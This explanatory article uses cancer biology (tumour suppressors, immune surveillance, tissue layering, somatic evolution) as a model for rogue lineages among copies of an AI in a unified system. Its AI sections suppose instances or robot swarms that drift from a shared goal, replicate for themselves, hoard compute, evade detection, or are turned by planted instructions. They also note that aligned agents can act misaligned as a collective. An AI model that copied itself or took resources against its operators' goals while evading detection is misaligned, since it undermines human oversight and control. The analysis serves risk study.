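# Cancer as a model for rogue lineages inside a unified AI system

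## What does it mean to compare cancer with rogue copies of an AI?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells multiply when they should not and spread into places where they do not belong. It kills about ten million people a year. An adult human body has tens of trillions of cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so a liver cell and a skin cell have nearly the same genome, though they use different parts of it. In a healthy body, both help keep the body alive. A cancer begins when one line of cells acquires changes that let it grow in ways that harm the body, and the cells pass those changes on each time they divide.

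AI developers now run populations that, like the cells of a body, come from one source and differ mostly in their circumstances. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Whoever holds the file can load it onto many machines and run many copies at once, each working on something different. If an operator gives a million copies a single goal, could one line of them start to work and multiply for its own benefit? Biologists have studied the same question in bodies for decades, and a few writers have asked whether their answers also apply to AI.

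### Cells, instances and lineages

A *lineage* is an ancestor, such as a cell or a running program, and everything copied from it, directly or through later copies. A *rogue lineage* is one that multiplies or takes resources against the interest of the larger unit it belongs to. Fast growth alone does not make a lineage rogue. Skin cells at the edge of a cut, for example, divide quickly, and this benefits the body.

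Biologists sort an animal's cells by whether their genes can pass to the next generation through eggs or sperm. The cells whose genes can do so are the *germline*, and the rest are *somatic cells*. A somatic cell may have billions of descendants, but with a few strange exceptions they all die when the body does. A tumour that kills its host therefore destroys itself too, but this doesn't hold the tumour back, because evolution among cells has no foresight.

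An *AI instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context (the text it is currently working from), memory and task. Two instances with identical weights can behave quite differently if their contexts differ. The closest equivalent of a germline is probably the stored weights file from which the operator starts new instances, because what happens to an instance while it works does not ordinarily change that file.

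A *unified AI system* is a large population of AI instances meant to act under one goal, but it is uncertain whether they would keep to it. Small versions already exist. Shen, Zhu and colleagues study teams of AI agents that collaborate toward a common goal in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. Carl Shulman describes a far more ambitious version, "superorganisms", which are groups of copied digital minds whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake.

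The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government without any AI could be a singleton, and a company's fleet of AI instances could be unified without ruling anything. The cancer question matters most for a unified AI system that is also a singleton. When a tumour kills an elephant, other elephants survive, but a singleton has no others of its kind. If a rogue lineage brought it down, that lineage would be its most likely successor.

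### How a faster copier takes over

Natural selection alone can lead a lineage of cells to overcome the body, without any cell intending it. It requires three conditions: members of a population must differ from one another (variation), their copies must tend to share those differences (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many copies each member leaves (unequal reproduction).

A small calculation shows how little it takes. Imagine a population with room for 1,000 members, which may be cells or programs. Of these, 990 are workers: each does one unit of useful work per generation and copies itself at the normal rate. The other ten do no useful work and put the effort they save into copying, so that they leave 10 per cent more copies than a worker does. Copies resemble their parents, and because room is limited, the two types share the 1,000 places in each new generation in proportion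 to the copies they have made. If the fast copiers' share is now *p*, their share in the next generation is

1.1*p* / (1 + 0.1*p*).

Starting from *p* = 0.01 and applying the rule over and over gives these figures:

| Generation | Fast copiers' share of the population | Useful work, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 25 | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 54% | 46% |
| 75 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

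An observer who measured only total output would see a modest decline over the first 25 generations and a collapse over the next 50. A smaller copying advantage delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If the advantage is 1 per cent instead of 10, the fast copiers take about 920 generations, rather than 96, to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. The average rate of copying rises throughout, so anyone who judged the population by how well its members reproduce would conclude that it was thriving.

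The takeover stops if any one condition is missing. If there are no fast copiers at the start and no errors produce them, there is nothing to spread. If both types copy at the same rate, the rarer type's share stays near 1 per cent and moves only by chance. If the fast copiers' offspring are all ordinary workers, the type disappears after one generation, however many offspring it leaves. Cells plainly meet all three conditions, but researchers on "evolvable AI" disagree about whether AI copies do, or could.

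The example is much simplified. A single new variant often dies out by chance before it can spread, and a real tumour adds to the total number of cells and draws more of the body's supplies, as well as replacing healthy cells within a fixed space. But the conflict of interest is real. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, by researchers from Arizona State University's cancer evolution centre, describes how normal cells live for a limited time and distribute nutrients to one another, while cancer cells resist death, hide from the immune system and grow extra blood vessels to feed themselves. The researchers regard "cheating" as a literal description of this behaviour. Under the definition of a rogue lineage they are right, because the word need only mean taking the benefits of cooperation without sharing its burdens.

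Not every biologist explains cancer mainly through evolution. In *Somatic evolution of Cancer*, Baig, Kharate and Watve describe two leading interpretations. One is that cheater cells evolve. The other is that a cancer is a wound that fails to heal, growing because a normal repair programme never shuts off. They find substantial support for both interpretations, but also glaring anomalies. They also argue that cells need not evolve their means of escape from scratch. If so, a body has some of the machinery for cancer from birth, and a search for dangerous *new* traits would miss part of the problem. The evolutionary interpretation is still more useful for a comparison with AI, because it includes conditions that one can check in a population of programs.

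### A cancer on humanity, or a cancer inside the AI

People who liken AI to cancer often mean that AI is to human civilisation what a tumour is to the body. PulseAugur's *Superintelligence compared to cancer in LessWrong AI discussion* summarises a parable of this sort, in which a new "super-cell" that neither ages nor cooperates appears in a film of bacteria, outcompetes the ordinary cells and consumes them. The parable is about what happens to the weak when something stronger appears among them and has no obligations to them.

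The comparison here treats a unified AI system as the organism and its instances as the cells. The worry is that the system itself could develop a cancer.

The two claims need different evidence. An AI could be a disaster for humanity even if every one of its instances stayed perfectly loyal to the common goal, and that loyalty would make the disaster worse. A system that served people well could still produce a rogue lineage, and people would then suffer from the loss of the system or from the lineage itself. In this second comparison, "rogue" means bad for the larger unit, whatever that unit is for, rather than bad for humans, so a cancer would threaten a hostile AI as much as a friendly one.

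A group of AI instances can also go wrong without anything like a cancer. Shen and colleagues warn that agents individually given alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, can still act in misaligned ways as a collective. The fault then lies in how the agents work together. This can happen without any lineage breaking away or outgrowing the rest, so removing one family of copies might not fix the problem.

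### Who has argued that a machine could get cancer

The boldest claim, called "thought cancer", comes from an online forum. It concerns swarms of autonomous humanoid robots that build dams, power plants and data centres, and can also build more robots. Each robot represents a cell, and whatever finds and corrects faulty robots represents the immune system. The conjecture is that some robots in any such swarm will inevitably "dissociate", meaning they stop working towards the collective goal, and that some of these will go undetected. A dissociated robot that can also replicate threatens the whole swarm, because its descendants use up the resources that everything else depends on.

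The conjecture includes four routes to dissociation:

- **Unfamiliar input.** A robot meets a situation far from anything in its training, and the reasoning that follows corrupts its goal. It may then corrupt its neighbours' goals too.
- **Data corruption.** An error enters the blueprint from which robots build other robots, and the new ones lack some safety mechanism.
- **Long running time.** A robot that nobody resets goes on reasoning until its train of thought has carried it away from the goal.
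- **Attack.** A person or a rival state plants instructions that turn some of the robots.

The ways a robot can go rogue differ in how closely they resemble cancer. Data corruption is the closest match, because it is a copying error that every later copy inherits. A corrupted goal that passes from robot to robot is more like an infection, since the robots it reaches need not descend from the first one. Drift over a long run resembles a mutation only if the drifted robot passes its altered state to the robots it builds. If they start from a clean blueprint, the drift ends with that robot. An attacker can design a useful variant, whereas evolution depends on chance to produce one.

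The conjecture depends mostly on the word "inevitably", and the argument for that word is thin. With enough robots and enough time, even a very rare fault will probably occur somewhere, provided that its probability does not shrink as the swarm grows. But the dissociated robot must also escape detection, replicate, and pass its fault on. The argument that this will happen relies mainly on the analogy itself, which is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have not rid animals of cancer, so engineers will not rid swarms of it either. The conjecture also comes with a concession that makes it much less worrying: good engineering might hold the problem off for long enough for most practical purposes. The remaining disagreement is then about how often the problem would occur.

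Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about present machines, based on a theory of what cancer is. The theory's central concept is the "cognitive light cone", the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. Here, a goal is any state that a system acts to reach or restore, as a thermostat restores a temperature. A single cell's goals concern its own chemistry, over microns and minutes. Cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals can jointly pursue much larger goals. For example, an axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost limb, though none of its cells has any representation of a limb.

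On Levin's account, cancer cells drop out of this signalling network and their goals shrink back to their own scale. Moreddu and Levin (2025) write in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* that the rest of the body becomes merely "external environment" for the cells, which exploit it as their single-celled ancestors exploited theirs. The cells are as competent as before, but they maintain something smaller.

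It follows that only a system whose parts have goals of their own can get cancer. "For now, robot cancer is not an issue," write Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. Engineers build machines in layers, with error-correcting codes, so that the parts have very little autonomy and the layers above need not manage them. Pezzulo and Levin add that this could change, and they want AI designers to build from semi-autonomous components, as life does. Moreddu and Levin also recommend a change, because they count the machine's immunity to cancer as a limitation. They propose networks that spread their tasks from node to node as a tumour seeds new tumours. Some of the drawbacks they list resemble cancer itself, including uncontrolled proliferation of tasks and the parasitic draining of neighbouring machines.

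Levin's reassurance is sound for the parts he and his co-authors have in mind, the passive components of robots and computers. It is much weaker for a unified AI system, whose parts are AI instances with a lot of autonomy. They can make plans, use tools and, if their permissions allow, start further instances. Unlike a cell, though, an instance has no free-living ancestors whose habits it could fall back into. The nearest counterpart to a shrunken goal might be an instance that pursues its own assigned task to the detriment of other instances' tasks, for example by taking computing time that they need more. That would be a failure of the kind Levin describes, but the instance would start a rogue lineage only if it made copies that behaved the same way.

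Levin's account and the thought-cancer conjecture both assume that a whole was keeping its parts to a common purpose before some of them broke away. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) likewise treats cancer as a failure inside an already regulated system. In a human body, that regulation acts on trillions of cells at once and succeeds for most of a lifetime.

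## How do bodies keep their cells from multiplying for themselves?

Growing too fast is only one way a cell can stop cooperating with the rest of the body. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) reviewed tumours and tumour-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, groups whose complex multicellular forms evolved separately at least seven times. They found that cells in all these organisms cooperate in five ways, and that cancer can break down each one.

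| What a cooperating cell does | What a cheating cell does instead |
|---|---|
| Divides only when the body needs new cells | Divides without restraint |
| Dies when it is damaged or no longer needed | Survives |
| Does the specialised work of its tissue | Loses its speciality, or never acquires one |
| Takes its share of oxygen and nutrients | Draws extra supplies, for instance by making new blood vessels grow towards it |
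| Helps to maintain its surroundings, such as the mesh of proteins that supports a tissue | Breaks down the mesh and invades |

Loss of specialisation appeared in every form of multicellular life, although the standard lists of cancer's hallmarks omitted it. Most well-understood defences against cheating cells act on cell division and death, because a cell that cannot divide, or that dies at once, cannot start a lineage.

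### Brakes on division

A cell that is about to divide grows, copies its DNA and then splits in two. At several points, called checkpoints, the process halts unless certain conditions hold. Before copying begins, the cell needs growth signals from its surroundings and reasonably intact DNA. Before it splits, it must have finished copying its DNA, and every chromosome must be attached to the fibres that will pull its two copies apart.

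A protein called RB controls when a cell starts copying its DNA. Its name comes from retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer that usually begins when a cell in the retina loses both working copies of the RB gene. In a resting cell, RB binds to a group of proteins called E2F, which would otherwise switch on the genes for copying DNA. Growth signals activate enzymes that attach phosphate groups to RB. RB then releases E2F, and the cell commits to dividing. A cell that lacks RB can start copying its DNA without a growth signal. The RB gene is therefore a *tumour-suppressor gene*, a gene whose loss favours cancer because its product halts cell division, repairs damage or triggers cell death.

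The most studied tumour suppressor, p53, responds to damage. Healthy cells make p53 all the time, but another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction within minutes, so little of it builds up. When DNA breaks, enzymes that detect the break alter p53 and MDM2 so that they no longer bind well to each other. p53 then builds up and switches on other genes. One of these produces p21, which blocks the enzymes that disable RB, so the cell pauses division. Others help repair the DNA. If the damage is severe or persistent, p53 can stop the cell from ever dividing again, a state called *senescence*, or trigger the cell's death.

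Most mice without p53 grow into apparently normal adults, but the majority develop cancer at about six months of age, according to *p53 as an intervention target for cancer and aging*. In *Timed Somatic Deletion of p53 in Mice Reveals Age-Associated Differences*, Hinkal, Parikh and Donehower (2009) removed the gene later in life, from many tissues at once. Mice that lost p53 at three months went longer without tumours than mice that lost it at six or twelve months. This is probably because cells with cancer-promoting mutations accumulate with age and p53 suppresses them. If so, an ordinary middle-aged mouse already contains many cells that could start a tumour if p53 failed.

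### Cell death and the limit on divisions

*Apoptosis* is a cell's regulated self-destruction. When p53 triggers it, the cell's mitochondria leak a protein, which activates enzymes that take the cell apart from within. Neighbouring cells or passing immune cells absorb the pieces. Many cells also die this way if they stop receiving survival signals from the cells around them, so a cell that wanders into the wrong tissue tends to die there.

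*Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* concludes from its models that programmed death probably arose among single-celled organisms, and that bodies later put it to new uses.

Another safeguard limits how many times a cell can divide. The ends of each chromosome carry repeated stretches of DNA called telomeres, which shorten a little each time an ordinary body cell divides. When they become too short, the cell reacts as it would to broken DNA and stops dividing. Human connective-tissue cells in a laboratory dish reach this limit after roughly 50 divisions. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild telomeres. Germline cells make plenty of it, some stem cells make a little, and most other body cells make almost none.

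A limit of 50 divisions would still allow a single cell to leave about 10<sup>15</sup> descendants, weighing around a tonne, if all of them survived and kept dividing. The limit restrains real tumours because many of their cells die, so a lineage goes through far more divisions than its final size would suggest. The first cell to cheat has also usually used up some of its divisions by then.

### Immune surveillance

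RB, p53, apoptosis and telomere limits operate inside the cell they restrain, so a mutation in that cell can disable them. In *immune surveillance*, by contrast, the immune system detects and kills abnormal cells from the outside.

Almost every cell displays on its surface small fragments of the proteins it is making. Each killer T cell has a receptor that fits only certain fragments. While T cells mature in the thymus, a gland in the chest, most of those that bind strongly to the body's normal fragments die. The survivors react mainly to fragments that healthy cells don't display, such as pieces of a virus or of a mutated protein. When a killer T cell finds a match, it delivers enzymes that set off apoptosis in the target.

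A cell could avoid T cells by displaying no protein fragments, but natural killer cells, another kind of immune cell, may then attack it. The molecules that hold the fragments in place also inhibit natural killer cells, so a cell that has lost these molecules becomes a target, especially if it also shows signs of stress.

Immune surveillance can miss tumours because they consist of the body's own cells. A lineage that cheats by making normal proteins in the wrong amounts gives T cells little to recognise. Still, people who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get cancer about twice as often as other people, which suggests that surveillance does prevent some cases. The figure overstates its effect on ordinary mutant cells, because viruses cause many of the extra cancers.

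### Few stem cells and many disposable descendants

The arrangement of a tissue can prevent cancers without any need to detect mutant cells. In 1975 the molecular biologist John Cairns drew attention to the structure of tissues that constantly renew themselves, such as skin and the lining of the gut. A few long-lived *stem cells* sit at the base. Their descendants divide several more times, specialise and are soon shed, so a mutation that arises in one of them usually leaves the body with it. The stem cells also live in small, separate groups, so a variant that outgrows its neighbours can normally take over only its own group.

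Derényi and Szöllősi (2017), in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, worked out how much such layering reduces the number of cell divisions. This matters because each division is a chance for copying errors. They consider a patch of human skin of 10 square millimetres, which one stem cell maintains for 80 years. The patch sheds about 10,000 cells a day, or about 300 million in all. If *N* is the number of cells shed and *n* is the number of layers of dividing cells, the smallest possible number of divisions along the longest lineage is

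*D* = *n*(*N*<sup>1/*n*</sup> − 1) + 2,

as long as *n* is no greater than log<sub>2</sub>(*N*), which is about 28 here. Slightly beyond that point the number of divisions reaches its minimum.

The table applies their results to the patch of skin. For comparison, it includes a flat population of 10,000 equal cells that all divide once a day, with half of the resulting cells shed.

| How the patch makes 300 million cells | Divisions along a lineage |
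|---|---|
| One stem cell produces every shed cell directly | 300 million |
| 10,000 equal cells each divide daily | 29,000 |
| 5 layers of dividing cells | 245 |
| 10 layers | 62 |
| About 29 layers (the optimum) | 30 |

With ten layers, each layer produces about seven times as many cells as the one below it. The stem cell needs to divide about seven times in 80 years. The next nine layers add about six divisions each, and the final division adds one, for a total of 62. That is less than a four-hundredth of the number in the flat population. Layering also makes a limit on divisions practical. If cells could divide only 50 times, a flat patch of skin would wear out in under two months, while a layered one could last for most of a lifetime.

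The model describes the best a layered tissue could do, and real tissues are messier. Biologists have not identified every layer, and some stem cells divide often. But Derényi and Szöllősi point to earlier data on 31 cancers that fit their argument. Across tissues, a hundredfold increase in stem-cell divisions goes with only about a tenfold increase in cancer. Tissues with rapid turnover seem better protected, and having more layers could be part of the reason.

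Their calculation leaves out selection, which layering also weakens. A mutant in an upper layer can found a lasting lineage only if it both divides faster and stops moving towards the exit. Werner, Dingli and Traulsen (2013), in *A deterministic model for the occurrence and dynamics of multiple mutations*, found that layered tissues strongly suppress cells with several mutations. However, a tissue cannot maximise both benefits. Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi (2022), in *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation*, argue that a tissue's structure reflects a balance between limiting cell divisions and keeping cells firmly committed to specialising.

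### Why cheating does not build up over generations

Most animals set aside their germline early in development. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss argued that this closes a route for selfish cell lineages to pass from one body to the next. A mutation that makes a skin cell divide faster may spread through the skin, but the animal's offspring don't inherit it, so with rare exceptions every tumour has to start over from nearly normal cells.

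In 2001, Richard Michod and Denis Roze modelled how a separate germline could evolve. In their models, genes that set one up can spread because they reduce conflict among cells, particularly if germline cells divide less often or mutate less than other cells, so that offspring inherit fewer cheating mutations. Starting each body from a single cell also reduces conflict, because all its cells begin with the same genes. If a fertilised egg carries a serious cheating mutation, the whole body inherits it and is unlikely to survive and reproduce.

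Germline separation thus prevents selection from improving cheating cells over thousands of generations, although it does not stop selection within one lifetime. Over those same generations, selection among whole animals can improve the defences against cheats. A tumour therefore starts almost from scratch against protections that have been evolving since long before mammals existed.

### The price of stronger suppression

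p53 prevents tumours, but in 2002 Tyner and colleagues reported a mouse that seemed to show that more p53 is not necessarily better. They made it by deleting the first part of one copy of the p53 gene. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* explains that the resulting protein fragment escapes destruction because MDM2 cannot bind to it, and that it keeps the animal's normal p53 switched on.

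The mice were highly resistant to tumours, whereas more than 45 per cent of normal mice developed them. Yet the resistant mice lived an average of 96 weeks, compared with 118 for the normal ones. *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism* lists signs of early ageing in the mutants, including brittle bones, a curved spine, thin skin and wasted muscles. A plausible reason is that p53 was killing cells that the tissues needed for renewal, or stopping them from dividing. A second group of researchers made mice with a different shortened p53 and saw much the same pattern.

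Later experiments weakened the conclusion that strong suppression must cause ageing. "Super-p53" mice, which carry extra normal copies of the gene, as elephants do, did not age early. *Metabolic Regulation by p53 Family Members* reports that when these mice also had an extra copy of the gene for ARF, a protein that restrains MDM2, they lived longer than usual. The difference from Tyner's mice, whose p53 was constantly active, seems to be that the extra copies remained under normal control, so p53 rose strongly after damage and otherwise stayed low.

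The question is not entirely settled. *The Changes in the p53 Protein across the Animal Kingdom* describes people with a faulty MDM2 gene who have unusually stable p53 and age early. But their control of p53 is also faulty, so their condition fits the same explanation. The harm appears to come mostly from suppressing healthy cells. A defence that responds more strongly only when there is real damage could do much less harm.

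### Competition removes failing cells but favours cheats

Nelson and Masel (2017) argue more generally, in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, that suppression has a downside for the body however well it controls its genes. Cells can lose *vigour*, meaning that they function poorly, or *cooperation*, meaning that they contribute less to the body. A body needs cells with both, and Nelson and Masel assume that most harmful changes damage one or the other.

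Competition among cells affects the two faults in opposite ways. A feeble cell loses to its neighbours, and healthy cells take its place. A cheat spends less on the body and more on itself, so it wins. Let *v* be a cell's vigour, *c* its cooperation and *f* its ability to compete, and let *α* be the share of cells that actually compete. In a body of constant size, the averages change in each time step as follows:

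change in average *v* = *α* × cov(*v*, *f*) / (average *f*) − new damage to *v*

change in average *c* = *α* × cov(*c*, *f*) / (average *f*) − new damage to *c*

Here cov, the covariance, is positive if cells with more of one quantity tend to have more of the other, and negative if they tend to have less. Vigorous cells compete well, so the covariance of *v* and *f* is positive and competition can offset the damage to vigour. Cooperative cells compete badly, so the covariance of *c* and *f* is negative and competition adds to the damage. Vigour declines if *α* is zero and cooperation declines if *α* is above zero, so no setting of *α* prevents both declines.

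*Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer* (Michaels and Mahadevan, 2022) solves a version of this model exactly and shows how the decline depends on the strength of competition. In the simplest case, every cell starts healthy, and in each time step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its vigour and a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a cheat. Healthy cells multiply 30 per cent more slowly than vigorous cheats, and cooperative cells that have lost their vigour do not multiply at all. The table gives the share of cells that are still healthy. "Moderate" competition means that vigorous cheats multiply by 0.4 per cent per step, and "strong" means 2 per cent.

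| Time steps | No competition | Moderate competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 67% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 13% | 60% | under 1% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 32% | under 1% |
| 8,000 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

After 2,000 steps, the population without competition consists mostly of failing cells, and only about 2 per cent are cheats. Under strong competition, nearly all the cells are cheats. The same strong competition gave the healthiest body at step 500, so the best level of competition depends on how long the body has to last. It also depends on how much cooperating puts a cell at a disadvantage. Michaels and Mahadevan found that the greater this disadvantage, the less competition a body can tolerate. If cooperating cells had no disadvantage against cheats, a body could use any amount of competition to clear out failing cells.

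Evidence from animals provides some support for both halves of the argument. In the adult roundworm *C. elegans*, only germline cells still divide, and Nelson and Masel note that its cancers occur only there. Adult fruit flies get tumours in the gut and the germline, the places where their cells still divide. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes fly experiments in which disrupting competition among cells led to early ageing, while enhancing it lengthened life.

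The same review also contains evidence against a simple version of the trade-off. In both flies and mammals, normal cells can recognise and eliminate some neighbours with cancer-promoting mutations, so the fastest-dividing cells do not always win the competition in a real tissue. Where healthy cells can eliminate cheating cells as well as weak ones, the covariance of *c* and *f* need not be negative, and more competition could improve both traits for a time.

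### Is ageing therefore inevitable?

Nelson and Masel conclude that ageing is inevitable in multicellular organisms, even if natural selection against it were perfect. Wagner called their argument "as simple as it is powerful" in a commentary quoted by Bownds (2018) in *Forget about major life extension*, but others disputed it.

Cheong and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal that a body might escape this decline by switching between competition and cooperation. They cited Parrondo's paradox, a result in game theory in which alternating between two losing games can produce a win. Nelson and Masel rejected this argument in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox* (2018). *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* later used a model of the same kind and found that alternation can lengthen life and delay cancer.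 This result is useful but doesn't refute Nelson and Masel's original claim, because they had already allowed that changing the level of competition over time could slow the decline.

Josh Mitteldorf, who also builds mathematical models of ageing, objected more broadly. He wrote in *In the press this week* (2017) that a model can show that something is possible but never that it is impossible, since nature may not follow the model's assumptions. He also denied that mutations in body cells contribute much to human ageing, and cited Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen trees in Utah, whose age he gave as 80,000 years. If decline is inevitable but takes longer than that, the result has little practical meaning. Nelson and Masel concede that their model shows that decline must come but not how fast, and that good defences might slow it to a negligible rate. They also suggest that plants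 might last so long because rigid tissue keeps their cancerous cells from spreading, which lets plants tolerate more competition among their cells.

Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, is a harder case for Nelson and Masel's model, because its risk of death does not appear to rise with age. Dańko, Kozłowski and Schaible (2015) propose that it stays young by selecting against damaged cells and shedding them. Its stem cells form one large community, whereas more complex animals have many isolated pools in which damage can build up by chance. On this account, competition keeps Hydra's cells vigorous, as Nelson and Masel predict, but for some reason cheating cells do not take over. Hydra can get tumours, so it isn't immune to cheating. Either its decline is too slow for anyone to have noticed, or one of the model's assumptions fails for it.

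The assumption most likely to fail is that damage rarely affects vigour and cooperation together. If cheating cells were usually feeble as well, competition would remove both faults at once. Nelson and Masel give an example from the immune system. Young T cells in the thymus deteriorate faster than the stem cells in bone marrow that replenish them, so new arrivals tend to outcompete resident cells that are both weaker and more prone to cancer. This can continue only while the supply of undamaged cells lasts, and the body's stem cells that provide them gradually deteriorate or run out.

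## How does a cell lineage escape these checks?

A lineage has to collect several mutations to get past all of these defences, which usually takes decades. Nowell (1976) proposed in *The clonal evolution of tumor cell populations* that most tumours begin with one cell. Its descendants come to differ as they acquire further genetic changes, and selection among them favours more and more aggressive lines. Biologists call this *somatic evolution*, meaning mutation and selection among the cells of one body during its life. A *driver mutation* is one that a cell passes to its daughters and that helps the lineage expand. Most of the mutations in a tumour are *passengers*, which arose in the same cells but do nothing for the lineage.

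### From one mutation to a spreading tumour

The lining of the large bowel, where many cancers start, has about 15 million tiny pits called crypts. Each crypt holds about 2,000 cells, and a few stem cells near the bottom replenish the rest. A mutation in one of these stem cells will probably disappear before it does any harm. Calabrese and Shibata (2010) explain in *A simple algebraic cancer equation* that the stem cells in a crypt replace one another largely at random, so about every eight years the descendants of one stem cell replace all the others. The mutation survives only if that stem cell carried it.

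Suppose a mutation survives and affects KRAS, a protein that works as a switch. A growth signal at the cell's surface turns KRAS on by causing it to pick up a small molecule called GTP. KRAS turns itself off by breaking the GTP down. A change to a single amino acid can prevent this, and the cell then behaves as if the growth signal never stopped. One mutated copy of the gene is enough, because the faulty protein stays active whatever the normal copy does. The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) reports close to 200 known oncogenes, the genes that can drive growth in this way.

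A growth signal that is stuck on often makes the cell stop dividing permanently. Strong, abnormal signalling raises the level of ARF, the protein that restrains MDM2, so p53 builds up and halts division. Many moles are clusters of pigment cells that acquired a growth mutation, multiplied for a while and then stopped in this way.

To continue, the lineage must lose a tumour suppressor. One working copy of such a gene usually makes enough protein, so both copies have to fail. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per division, both will fail in the same division about once in a trillion divisions. Lineages therefore lose the copies one at a time, and growth after the first loss makes the second more likely. A single cell with one faulty copy would need about a million divisions to lose the other, but if it has already grown into a clone (a group of cells descended from one ancestor)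 of a million cells, the clone would need only about one round of division. The second loss can also be easier than the first, because a single error can remove a whole stretch of chromosome that includes the good copy.

In most bowel cancers the first suppressor to fail is the gene APC, often before KRAS mutates. APC limits a signal that keeps stem cells dividing at the bottom of the crypt. Without APC, cells that should mature and move out keep dividing and pile up into a polyp. Calabrese and Shibata suggest that even one faulty copy of APC helps a stem cell stay in the crypt. In people born with one faulty copy, a single stem cell's descendants take over a crypt about every 30 years instead of every eight, so a mutant lineage has longer to acquire its next change.

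Crowded and damaged cells in a growing polyp would normally kill themselves through apoptosis. The most common way to avoid this is to lose p53, which the Jackson Laboratory associates with more than half of human cancers. A lineage can also keep p53 and block a later step. The protein BCL-2 prevents mitochondria from releasing the molecule that starts apoptosis. In most cases of follicular lymphoma, a cancer of antibody-producing immune cells, two chromosomes have swapped pieces, placing the BCL-2 gene beside the DNA that keeps antibody genes switched on. The cells then make BCL-2 constantly.

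By now the lineage has divided many times and its telomeres are short. Short telomeres normally make cells stop dividing, but cells without p53 and RB continue. Their bare chromosome ends stick to one another, and the joined chromosomes tear when the cell splits. Most of the cells die. The rare survivors have usually switched telomerase back on, as have roughly nine in ten human cancers. The safeguard can make matters worse when it fails, because the tearing rearranges the genome and gives the surviving lineage many new variants at once.

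Some of these variants produce altered proteins that killer T cells can recognise. T cells destroy the cells that display fragments of these proteins, so cells that display fewer multiply in their place. A tumour cell may lose one type of display molecule and keep the others, which hides the altered fragment from T cells without provoking natural killer cells. It may also carry a surface protein that engages PD-1, a brake on T cells. Healthy bodies need this brake because an endless immune attack would destroy normal tissue. Drugs that block PD-1 free the T cells to attack again, and some tumours shrink as a result.

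Finally, the cells invade. They make less of the proteins that bind them to neighbouring cells, and they release enzymes that cut through the mesh beneath the bowel lining. Some reach the blood or the lymph, where most die, but a few settle in the liver or another organ and start new tumours. Researchers have not established which mutations, if any, this step requires. Calabrese and Shibata cite a comparison of bowel cancers with their secondary tumours, which found that an average of 97 per cent of the mutations in the secondary tumour were already present in the original. So a cell may have most of what it needs to spread by the time it becomes cancerous.

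The order of these steps and the genes involved vary from tumour to tumour, but the capabilities gained vary much less. Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg made this point in 2000 with a list of six "hallmarks" that nearly all cancers acquire. The list grew to eight in their textbook chapter (Hanahan and Weinberg, 2017) and to nine in the newest version, *Hallmarks of cancer* (Hanahan, 2026). The bowel lineage has gained six of the nine. The other three are a blood supply, an altered metabolism, and *plasticity*, the ability to leave a specialised state and move between cell types. Plasticity covers the loss of specialisation that Aktipis and colleagues had found missing from the older lists.

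A tumour gets some of these abilities from normal cells. According to Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*, the 2026 version of the hallmarks includes seven classes of normal cells that tumours recruit. Blood vessels, for example, grow towards a tumour because their cells respond normally to a chemical that tissues release when they are short of oxygen. The 2026 version also includes changes in how cells use their genes, which can provide a hallmark without any mutation. And losing p53 alone affects both cell division and cell death. Nine hallmarks therefore don't imply nine mutations, and the number of changes a cancer needs has to be estimated from other evidence.

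### How many changes does a cancer need?

The first estimates of how many changes a cell lineage needs to become a cancer came from death certificates. In the early 1950s, researchers noticed that cancer death rates among adults rise with roughly the sixth power of age, so doubling the age multiplies the yearly death rate by about 64. One of them, Carl Nordling, suggested that a cancer cell resulted from seven successive mutations. Armitage and Doll tested the idea on 17 types of cancer in England and Wales in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954). The theory that a cell lineage must collect several changes before it becomes a cancer is now called the *multistage model*.

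Its prediction follows from simple probability. Suppose that a cell needs *k* changes in a fixed order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening in any year. The chance that a particular change has happened by age *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*. The chance that the first *k* − 1 have all happened is proportional to *t* multiplied by itself *k* − 1 times. The last change has to happen in the year the cancer appears, and its chance of doing so does not depend on age. The yearly rate of new cancers is therefore proportional to

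*t*<sup>*k* − 1</sup>.

In Armitage and Doll's model, a death rate that rises with the sixth power of age implies that a cell needs seven changes to become cancerous. They found powers between about 5 and 6.5 for nine of the 17 cancers, including those of the stomach, colon and pancreas in both sexes. The other eight, including lung, breast and prostate cancer, fitted less well. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over a lifetime, such as smoking and hormones. That explanation is reasonable, but it lets the model fit almost any curve if the causes vary in the right way.

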